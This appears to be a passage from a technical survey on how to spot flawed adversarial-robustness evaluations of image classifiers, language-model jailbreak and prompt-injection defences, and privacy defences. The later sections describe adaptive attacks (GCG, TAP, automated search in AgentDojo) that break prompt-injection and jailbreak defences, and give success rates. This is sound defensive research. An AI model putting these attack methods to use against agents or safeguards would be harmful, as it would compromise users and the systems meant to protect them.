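The evaluation of ensemble diversity, discussed earlier, used a PGD attack with too few steps. It produced two odd results that no order check would have flagged. At a budget of 0.02, the defence looked more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8%. BIM also tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting point. Neither result is impossible, but together they led Tramèr and colleagues to suspect that the attacks had stopped too early.

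The error-correcting defence trains several networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and picks the class whose expected answers are closest to theirs. Accuracy fell as the attack budget grew, as it should, and the defence's designers called this "crucial evidence" that they weren't relying on gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible because, by the grey-image argument, it can't exceed about 10% there.

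The code for this defence passed each network's output through a sigmoid function and later took logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and used a margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class in turn, repeated each attack from five starting points, and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way.

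Mixup inference blends each input with several other images, classifies the blends and averages the scores. Accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered the small difference a warning, since an attack designed for a defence should do much better than one that ignores it. The designers' attack averaged several finished alterations, each produced by an attack that didn't work well. Attacking through the blending step lowered accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as the undefended network's 42.5%.

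Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. So no fixed set of attacks, or of comparisons between them, is enough to establish robustness. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defence completely.

### A loss that doesn't track success

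An attack can fail even if it finds the highest possible loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many of the evaluations they studied used losses without this property, so even a perfect optimiser could have returned an image the model still classified correctly.

An invented example shows how. A model has one detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The attacker wants it to misclassify a cat, and tries to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose that "dog" always has the highest score among them, and that the attacker must choose between two altered images:

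| Altered image | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Highest wrong score | "Dog" minus "cat" | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 6 | −3 | Cat |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Dog |

The attacker's loss is higher for image A, so a perfect optimiser submits A and fails, even though image B was available. The difference between the two scores ranks the images correctly because it is positive exactly when the model makes an error.

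The evaluation of one version of the defence with separate detectors, described earlier, had this fault. That version uses an ordinary classifier to choose a label, then uses only that class's detector to decide whether to accept the image. After fooling the classifier, the designers' attack raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, so it could raise the "truck" detector's score while the classifier's label was "dog". Tramèr and colleagues targeted the same class in both parts of the attack, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% with a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered images.

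Standard cross-entropy isn't fully consistent either. With three classes, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30, the loss is 0.92 and the prediction is right. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.55 and 0, the loss falls to 0.80 but the prediction is wrong. With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K and another class must have a higher one. When the loss is below log K, the prediction can be right or wrong.

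Croce and Hein point out that the margin on raw scores corresponds directly to the model's decision. Across 43 models, average accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 49.5% with the margin loss. Much of this difference may come from loss saturation, so it doesn't measure the effect of inconsistency alone.

An inconsistent loss can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified version of the same input. Comparing attacks may not expose this problem if they all use that loss. More PGD steps can bring the attacker closer to the correctly classified image. SPSA estimates the gradient of the same loss, and Square accepts changes that increase it. All three attacks can therefore miss misclassified images and still rank in the expected order. A label-only attack is a better test here because it doesn't use the loss. The evaluator can also save images from along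 each attack's path for the same input. If any correctly classified image has a higher loss than a misclassified one, the loss is inconsistent.

For some defences, better optimisation makes an attack easier to stop. One of the thirteen adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's raw scores change too much. According to Tramèr and colleagues, PGD drives the model's confidence in the wrong class abnormally high, and the defence detects this. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255.

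Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its raw scores matched that image's scores:

$$L(x') = \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Here x_t is the ordinary image and the attacker lowers the loss. This attack always fooled the classifier, and one version of the defence detected only 17% of the altered images. When the attack also averaged the loss over the random noise, that version detected none. The defence's designers had already tried averaging over the noise, but with the original PGD loss, which still pushed confidence too high.

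An attack with an inconsistent loss can still succeed. EMPIR, another of the thirteen defences, takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, even though fooling two of the three is enough. This simple attack lowered accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. They would have needed a consistent loss only if it had failed.

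### The binarization test

To find out whether all the attacks are failing together, an evaluator can run them on a model known to have adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann and colleagues developed this idea into the binarization test, which builds the broken model from the defence itself. The test works as follows for a defence that ends in an ordinary linear layer.

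1. **Remove the last layer.** The remaining layers turn an image into a list of features. They stay exactly as they were, including anything that interferes with gradients.
2. **Draw images around a test image.** Most come from inside the budget, at most 95% of the way to its edge. At least one comes from a corner of the permitted region, where every value has changed by the full budget. This is the planted adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues usually used 999 inner images and one planted one.
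3. **Train a new last layer with two classes.** It must put the original image and all the inner images in one class and the planted example in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, the evaluator skips this test image.
4. **Match the original model's scores.** The evaluator rescales the new layer so that its raw scores cover the same range as before. Otherwise, a fault such as loss saturation might disappear with the old layer.
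5. **Run the original attack.** It starts from the test image, with the original budget and settings, and succeeds if it finds any permitted image in the second class. At least one exists by construction.
6. **Run a random search.** The evaluator tries about as many random images as the attack tried. If random search does as well as the attack, the attack has shown no skill.

The evaluator repeats this for many test images, with a new last layer for each. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 95% to pass.

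The rounding model from earlier shows why this works. Suppose the input is 0.40 and the budget is 0.052. Inner images lie between 0.3506 and 0.4494, and all of them round to 0.4. The planted example is 0.452, which rounds to 0.5, so a new last layer can separate the two groups. PGD starts at 0.40, where the slope is zero, so it never moves and fails the test. With BPDA, it climbs to 0.452 and passes. A single random draw succeeds about 1.9% of the time, and at least one of 20 draws succeeds about 32% of the time. Random search therefore beats PGD on a model where an adversarial example certainly exists.

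The test wouldn't work on the original example, where the input is 0.42 and the budget is 0.1. An inner image at 0.51 and a planted one at 0.52 both round to 0.5, so no last layer can classify them differently. The evaluator would have to skip that input.

Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted example. An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything near the test image. In the inverted version, the detector must reject the planted example, and the attacker has to find an image that is both misclassified and rejected. An attack has to pass both, which is difficult if it ignores the detector.

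### What the test found

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also studied. The original attacks failed the test on eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of these, so the test agreed with those findings. The other two results were more informative because nobody had broken those defences yet.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack in the original evaluation found an adversarial example on only 4% of the test's modified models. The attack code left the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features, in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 100% on the test and lowered the defence's robust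 accuracy to 1% or less.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack did not target the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

According to the paper's abstract, stronger attacks that break the defences pass the test, but the detailed results are more mixed. Four of the thirteen improved attacks still failed the test, although they scored better on it than the originals and greatly reduced the measured robustness. An attack can therefore break a defence and still miss many adversarial examples.

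Zimmermann and colleagues also used one of these four cases, the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, to study how the test's difficulty affects the scores. They moved the boundary between the new layer's two classes closer to the planted example, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. The scores of the original PGD attack, APGD and random search all fell, while FAB stayed at 100%. FAB was also the attack that had lowered the real defence's accuracy to 0.71%.

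Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. EMPIR's original attack worked properly but pushed each image away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct one, so it corrected some of the model's existing mistakes. The binarization test can't detect this error because its two-class model always labels the starting image correctly. For the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to provide much evidence about the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that using many more inner images would have made the test hard enough.

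A failed test shows that the attack can miss an adversarial example in a model very similar to the defence. It doesn't prove that the attack missed any in the real defence, and it gives no corrected accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to a mistake in a proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem without showing that it is false. An inversion is stronger evidence in this respect, because it provides adversarial examples for the real model and a minimum size for the error.

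A passed test means only that the attack can find this kind of planted example. Since the modified model has a single wrong class, the test can't show when an untargeted attack fails because it pursues a class it can never reach. The test also replaces the last layer, which may remove the fault it is meant to detect. For the error-correcting defence, Zimmermann and colleagues trained an ensemble of new layers to mirror the original design. Defences with more unusual final stages may need their own version of the test, and building one may be impossible for some.

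The evaluator also has to choose how hard to make the test, because any attack passes if it is too easy and even a good attack fails if it is too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse. This gives the evaluator some freedom to adjust the test until the attack passes. A report should therefore include the settings and the success rates of both the attack and random search, because a 98% success rate is weak evidence that the attack is good if random search reaches 90%.

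### False alarms

An apparent inversion can also be mistaken. The most obvious cause is an attack that exceeds its budget, as in the early report on "Ensemble everything everywhere". The evaluator can confirm this by measuring how far each saved image is from the original, then clip any image over the limit back into the permitted region and test it again. If the model still misclassifies the clipped image, that image is a valid adversarial example and the inversion stands for that input.

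Small differences in the budget matter too. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Saving an altered image in an ordinary file rounds a change of 7.65 levels to 8, which is over the limit, so the evaluator should save the exact values. The attack also has to use the same norm as the claim it tests. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.5. Fooling it with max-norm changes of up to 0.1 is useful to know but doesn't refute the claim, because a change of 0.1 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of about 5.5.

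A reversal can also occur by chance when the two attacks are evaluated on different test images. Recomputing both accuracies on the images the evaluations share fixes this. If the weaker attack breaks none of the shared images that the stronger attack fails to break, there is no evidence of an inversion.

Both evaluations must also use the same definition of success. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change in the model's label, even if the original label was wrong. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. A black-box attack changes the label on 40 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20, and its evaluator counts all 55 changes as successes. A white-box attack causes errors on 50 of the 80, and its evaluator counts only those. The black-box attack appears stronger, although it caused ten fewer new errors. Counting only the images that the model classified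 correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it gives the correct order.

A sound gradient attack can lose to a gradient-free one because it was given less computation. Twenty PGD steps take 20 forward and 20 backward passes through the network, while Square's standard run takes up to 5,000 forward passes. If Square breaks a few images that PGD missed, the accuracy measured with PGD is too high, but the model's gradients may be fine, in which case it would be wrong to diagnose gradient masking.

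To settle it, the evaluator gives PGD more steps on those images and keeps doubling the number until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255, although in one case researchers needed a million. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If the longer run succeeds on those images, PGD's only problem was that it had too few steps.

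If the longer run doesn't help, the evaluator should try other step sizes before attributing the result to the model. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off early, at a lower loss than APGD reached, so a flat curve doesn't prove that an attack has found everything it could. They also compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using cross-entropy. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where an extreme step size of twice the budget worked best. Losing to a supposedly weaker algorithm is therefore a good reason to check for masking, though it doesn't prove that masking is present.

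A randomised model can produce a false inversion if the evaluator tests each image only once. Tramèr and colleagues found a related problem in a defence that classifies images by trying to reconstruct them. A simple attack that tried random noise a few thousand times lowered the defence's accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. The drop came from the repeated tries rather than the noise. The model misclassified even unaltered digits on 5% to 10% of queries, so an attacker could submit the same digit until the model made a mistake.

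The right control is the unaltered image. The evaluator submits the original and the altered image the same number of times, with fresh random draws, and compares the error rates. If the rates are about the same, the attack has achieved nothing, however many successes it recorded during its search. Against the reconstruction defence, a better attack produced altered digits that fooled the model about 90% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the randomness, the success rate rose to 100%, which supported their view that the remaining failures came from the model's own variability. If the threat model allows resubmission, the model's occasional errors are a real weakness, but both attackers can exploit them equally.

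In the last kind of false alarm, the weaker attack uses information its threat model forbids, such as when a supposedly black-box attack reads the model's weights. As with a transfer attack built from the target's own weights, the result isn't a strict inversion, but the white-box accuracy it contradicts is still too high. The evaluator should list everything each attack reads, remove whatever its threat model doesn't allow, and rerun the attack.

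The stronger attack's figure may still be valid if the forbidden information is a secret that neither attacker should have, such as the random numbers the defence will use on its next query. An evaluator can accidentally leak these numbers by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every query. A black-box attack could then tune an image to the exact numbers used in the final test. Repeating that test with new seeds shows whether the image works without the leak.

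Carlini and colleagues say that a defender should be able to replace a secret easily, and that an attacker shouldn't be able to extract it by querying the model. Fresh random numbers meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector that the defence adds to every output doesn't qualify as a secret, even if the defender hides it, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Recovering the vector this way is allowed in a black-box attack, and any inversion that results is genuine.

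## Applying the check to language models and privacy defences

Evaluations of language models and privacy defences usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. A higher rate means a weaker defence, so the stronger attacker's rate should be at least as high as the weaker one's, which is the reverse of the order expected for robust accuracy. The measured success rate is a lower bound on the true rate, whereas measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

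Most of this work covers jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

### Which orders carry over to text

An attacker with a language model's weights can still do everything that an attacker with query access can. Several other orders are also strict.

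| Stronger attacker | Weaker attacker | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Has the weights | Sends queries | Strict |
| Sees the probability of each possible word | Sees only the finished text | Strict |
| May add up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) | May add up to 10 | Strict |
| Knows the defence | Doesn't know it | Strict |
| Knows the user's exact task | Knows only the type of task | Strict |
| Chooses new tokens using gradients | Chooses them at random | Expected, but often wrong |

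The unlimited-budget test doesn't carry over, because a language model may refuse a request however long the attacker's text is.

Gradients are also less useful for text. PGD can change a pixel value slightly, whereas a text attacker has to replace whole tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers v, and the gradient estimates how the loss would change if token b replaced token a:

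$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (v_b - v_a)^\top \nabla_{v_a} L$$

This estimate is reliable only for small moves, and the nearest other token may be far away. Suppose each list has one number. The current token is at 0, where the loss the attacker wants to lower is 5 and its slope is −2. The possible replacements are at 1 and −1. The gradient estimate gives losses of 3 and 7, but the real losses are 6 and 2. An attacker who trusts the gradient therefore picks the token at 1, although trying both would show that the token at −1 is better.

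Automated white-box search can succeed less often than simple search or people typing prompts. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference is evidence about the search. Someone with the weights could also have used the more successful method, so the higher success rate is a lower bound on what either attacker can achieve.

### Text attacks on problems with known solutions

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether the white-box text attacks of the time were strong enough to measure robustness. Two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could change up to 30 tokens to make a chatbot produce a toxic phrase. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time against Vicuna, a model trained to avoid such output. The low success rate could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

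To find out which, the researchers used brute force to build test cases known to have a solution. They used GPT-2, a small and already old model, to limit the computation needed.

1. They took a piece of text that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost always "Obama".
2. They put many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million, and recorded how GPT-2 continued each time.
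3. They made the rarest continuation the target. If the text before "Barack" ends in an opening bracket, for instance, GPT-2 may continue with a closing one.
4. They asked each attack to find any sequence that produced the target.

The targets had a probability of about one in a million, and the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. The researchers then repeated the test with more tokens than the known solution needed.

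| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force necessarily scores 100%, because it supplied the solutions. A fresh random search is a fairer comparison. If one sequence in a million works, a million random tries will find at least one about 63% of the time, although the search may take far more computation than ARCA used.

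Both attacks succeed more often with more tokens, as expected, so an order check on the budget would not have detected that they missed most of the solutions. The test is also more direct than the one with planted solutions for image models, which replaces the model's last layer. GPT-2 was unchanged, so every failure is a miss on the original model. But the targets were harmless, and the test doesn't prove that Vicuna had toxic outputs for the attacks to find.

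More evidence came from models that accept both images and text, some of them built on Vicuna. Running PGD on the image made these models produce the chosen toxic text every time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed, but they could not be sure, because an image may affect the model in ways that no text can.

### Twelve defences re-tested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attack prompts, or general-purpose attacks with little computation, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks were adapted to the defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from a reported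 2% to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method for resisting jailbreaks, it rose to 100%.

The table compares two attacks on several defences, using the same prompt-injection tests in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a language model acts as an agent with tools such as email. The first attack is AgentDojo's fixed prompt. The second is an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per test case.

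| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search beats the fixed prompt everywhere, as it should. The fixed prompt is useless for testing defences on GPT-5 Mini because, as the first row shows, it never works even without a defence.

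In the table, the search succeeded more often on GPT-5 Mini with the Protect AI filter than with no defence. This is not an inversion, because the two rates cover different test cases. The researchers excluded some cases for that filter alone, since it sometimes removed information that the attacker was meant to steal, which made those cases impossible.

RPO is a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. A gradient attack, which needs the target's weights, succeeded against it 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which trained another model to write the attacks, succeeded 98% of the time. Because this method needs the target's word probabilities but not its weights, the result is a small inversion. It hardly matters here, since either attack alone breaks the defence. Despite the gradient attack's success, Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable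 and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%). The other nine are inverted cases wherever the search had at least as much access as the participants, which it generally did. Participants didn't know the models' names or whether a defence was present, whereas the search against filters could see the filter's confidence score.

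This doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search, because hundreds of people could try each case, while the search had one run with no restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded on about 75%, and the search beat the other two. But unequal effort doesn't matter for the order check, so the search's failures on those nine cases aren't evidence of robustness.

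The competition's average success rates are much less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter. A filter can only block text, so it shouldn't make attacks easier. The rates probably differ because people submitted different attacks in the two challenges. Running every submission both with and without the filter would show whether this is the reason.

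### White-box and black-box attacks on the same agent

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) directly compares attacks with different levels of access. It tests them against Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, on 80 AgentDojo cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.

Their white-box attack was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to propose token replacements, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. It optimised 30 tokens for 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step. Their black-box attack was TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), in which one language model writes attacks, another scores the results and the search continues from the most promising ones. The researchers ran both attacks four times per case, or four times per training set for attacks meant to work on many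 tasks. They tested every result six times because the agent doesn't always respond the same way.

| Attack on Qwen3-4B | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, white-box | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, black-box, with GPT-5 writing the attacks | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, black-box, with GPT-5 Mini writing the attacks | 36.6% | 10.7% |

With GPT-5 as the writer, TAP beat GCG by about 21 points in both columns. TAP had more freedom, because it could write any injected text while GCG could only add tokens around a fixed request. The threat model allowed both, so this is still a hardness inversion, and GCG's success rate is at least 21 points too low as an estimate of what a white-box attacker can do.

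The last row shows how easily an evaluator could have missed the inversion. With the weaker writer, TAP's rate for many tasks fell below GCG's, which is the expected order, even though Qwen3-4B had not changed.

Hofer and colleagues then replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random ones, leaving everything else the same. On two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The gradients were therefore contributing little, if anything, to the attack's success.

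A second inversion concerns the attacker's knowledge of the task. Against GPT-5, attacks built for many tasks worked at least once on 30% of the cases, compared with about 14% for attacks built for the exact task. Hofer and colleagues see a trade-off in which attacks built for many tasks cover more cases but work less reliably on each. But an attacker who knows the exact task can also use an attack built for many tasks, so the 14% figure understates the share of cases that attacker can break by at least 16 points.

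AgentDojo has a partial substitute for the unlimited-budget test, which is to give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request from its user. If the agent can't do the task even then, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Hofer and colleagues suspect that Gemma3-4B, another model they tested, resisted attacks partly because it was bad at using tools.

White-box attacks on text sometimes beat black-box ones. *WADBERT* (2026), a classifier that detects attacks on websites, held up reasonably well against four black-box attacks but less well against a white-box attack that used gradients to rank words by importance. Gradients may be more useful for finding the important words than for predicting the effect of replacing them.

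### Inversions in privacy attacks

Privacy evaluations can have the same problem. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An attacker who sees the model's confidence scores can work out the predicted label from them, so they should do at least as well as an attacker who sees only the label.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found defences under which label-only attacks, which use less information, beat existing attacks based on confidence scores. The defences altered the scores but left other signs of membership, so they stopped the score-based attacks but had little or no effect on the label-only ones. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also reports that label-only attacks sometimes beat score-based ones.

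Model inversion tries to reconstruct the training data itself, such as a recognisable face of someone in it. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) describes a label-only attack that clearly beat a black-box attack with access to more detailed model outputs, and came close to the best white-box attacks. The paper therefore suggests that white-box attacks might have room for improvement.

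Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, re-tested face classifiers under 13 conditions and found that one white-box attack could be improved considerably. One condition had no defence, and eight had practical privacy defences. Another used an experimental training method that deliberately makes a model easy to fool with adversarial examples. The last three used ordinary training techniques: MixUp, which blends training images, and two strengths of adversarial training.

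The standard attack, PPA (Plug-and-Play Attack), uses a generator that turns a list of numbers into a face. It adjusts those numbers until the classifier recognises the target person. Smith and colleagues kept the generator and the classifiers fixed but made the initial learning rate, which controls the step size, ten times larger. They also replaced the loss with cross-entropy in one version of the attack and a modified cross-entropy in another. For C people, the modified loss has this slope with respect to the target's raw score:

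$$\frac{\partial L_\alpha}{\partial o_c} = p_c - \left(1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}\right)$$

Here p_c is the probability the classifier assigns to the target person. Ordinary cross-entropy has α = 0, so its slope approaches 0 as p_c approaches 1, which is the loss saturation described earlier. With the study's setting of α = −0.05, the slope approaches about −0.05 instead, so the attack can keep improving the face.

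The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier identified as the right person. All results are for one network design, ResNet-152, trained on FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The "best attack" is whichever of the standard attack and its two modified versions recovered the most faces. The last two columns show how much privacy each defence appears to add, calculated as the undefended model's rate minus the defence's rate under the same heading.

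| Model | Standard attack | Best attack | Apparent benefit before | Apparent benefit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | – | – |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 71.8 points | 27.7 points |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 67.2 points | 51.0 points |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% | 48.0 points | 47.7 points |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 43.2 points | 37.9 points |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 42.2 points | 9.6 points |
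| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 36.7 points | 26.5 points |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 34.9 points | 33.8 points |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 6.9 points | 9.3 points |

All eight defences leaked more than the standard attack had shown, but so did the undefended model. Trap-MID lost more than three-quarters of its apparent benefit and NegLS about three-fifths, while the two RoLSS defences lost almost none. The RoLSS defences also made the models less accurate at recognising people. On CelebA, another dataset of celebrity faces, NegLS's leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

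Every attack in the study used the model's weights and gradients. The attackers had the same access and differed only in how well they searched, so none of these results is a true hardness inversion. But the standard attack was under-tuned, so its leakage figures are too low, just as a PGD result is wrong if FGSM beats it.

A black-box test might not have revealed the problem. In *From Head to Tail* (2025), the standard white-box attack ranked the right person first for 59% to 100% of the targets on models with several of these defences, while none of the three black-box attacks exceeded 41%. *Trap-MID* (2024) reported 0% accuracy for a label-only attack on its own defence, where the attack had struggled to find starting points. Those results were in the expected order, but such weak black-box attacks couldn't show whether the white-box attack was well tuned.

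The evaluation of NegLS in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), which reported 14.3% leakage on FaceScrub, came close to exposing the defence's weakness. According to Smith and colleagues, it included attacks with other losses and other learning rates, but none that combined cross-entropy with a higher learning rate.

The new settings aren't always better. With IF-GMI, another white-box attack, they increased leakage on three of the 13 FaceScrub models and reduced it on the other ten. One of the three was NegLS, where leakage rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. An evaluator should therefore run the modified attacks alongside the original.

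An attack's measured success also depends on which classifier evaluates the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended model, the adversarially trained classifier recognised fewer faces than the usual one. Evaluating two attacks with different classifiers could therefore create a false hardness inversion or hide a real one.

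### What to report

A reader can check the order only if the report gives enough detail about each attack:

- **Access.** List what the attacker could see: weights, word probabilities, finished text, the defence's design and the user's task. Include any other model that helped write the attacks, since changing the writer was enough to reverse the order on Qwen3-4B.
- **Permitted changes.** State how much text the attacker could add and where. For model inversion, name the generator and any other data the attacker had.
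- **Queries.** Count calls to the target separately from calls to helper models. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that different budgets make jailbreak success rates hard to compare, because a method may look better only because it made more calls to the target. Even equal query counts can mislead if one attack also uses gradients, as *WADBERT* warns.
- **Computation and time.** *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists both as limits on an attacker, alongside queries. Give the number of steps, restarts and hours on named hardware. On Qwen3-4B, a GCG run for one task took about 1.5 hours and a TAP run about 0.6, so GCG didn't lose for lack of computing time.
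- **Success rule.** Say who or what judged success, how many times each attack ran and how many of those runs had to work. A case that counts as broken after one success in 24 tries isn't comparable with one that had a single try.
- **Results for each test case.** Give every attack's result on every case, including failures, and save the attack text or reconstructed image where it is safe to do so. The averages of 24.1% and 45.2% on Qwen3-4B prove an inversion, but only the results for the 80 separate cases would show how many GCG missed and TAP broke.
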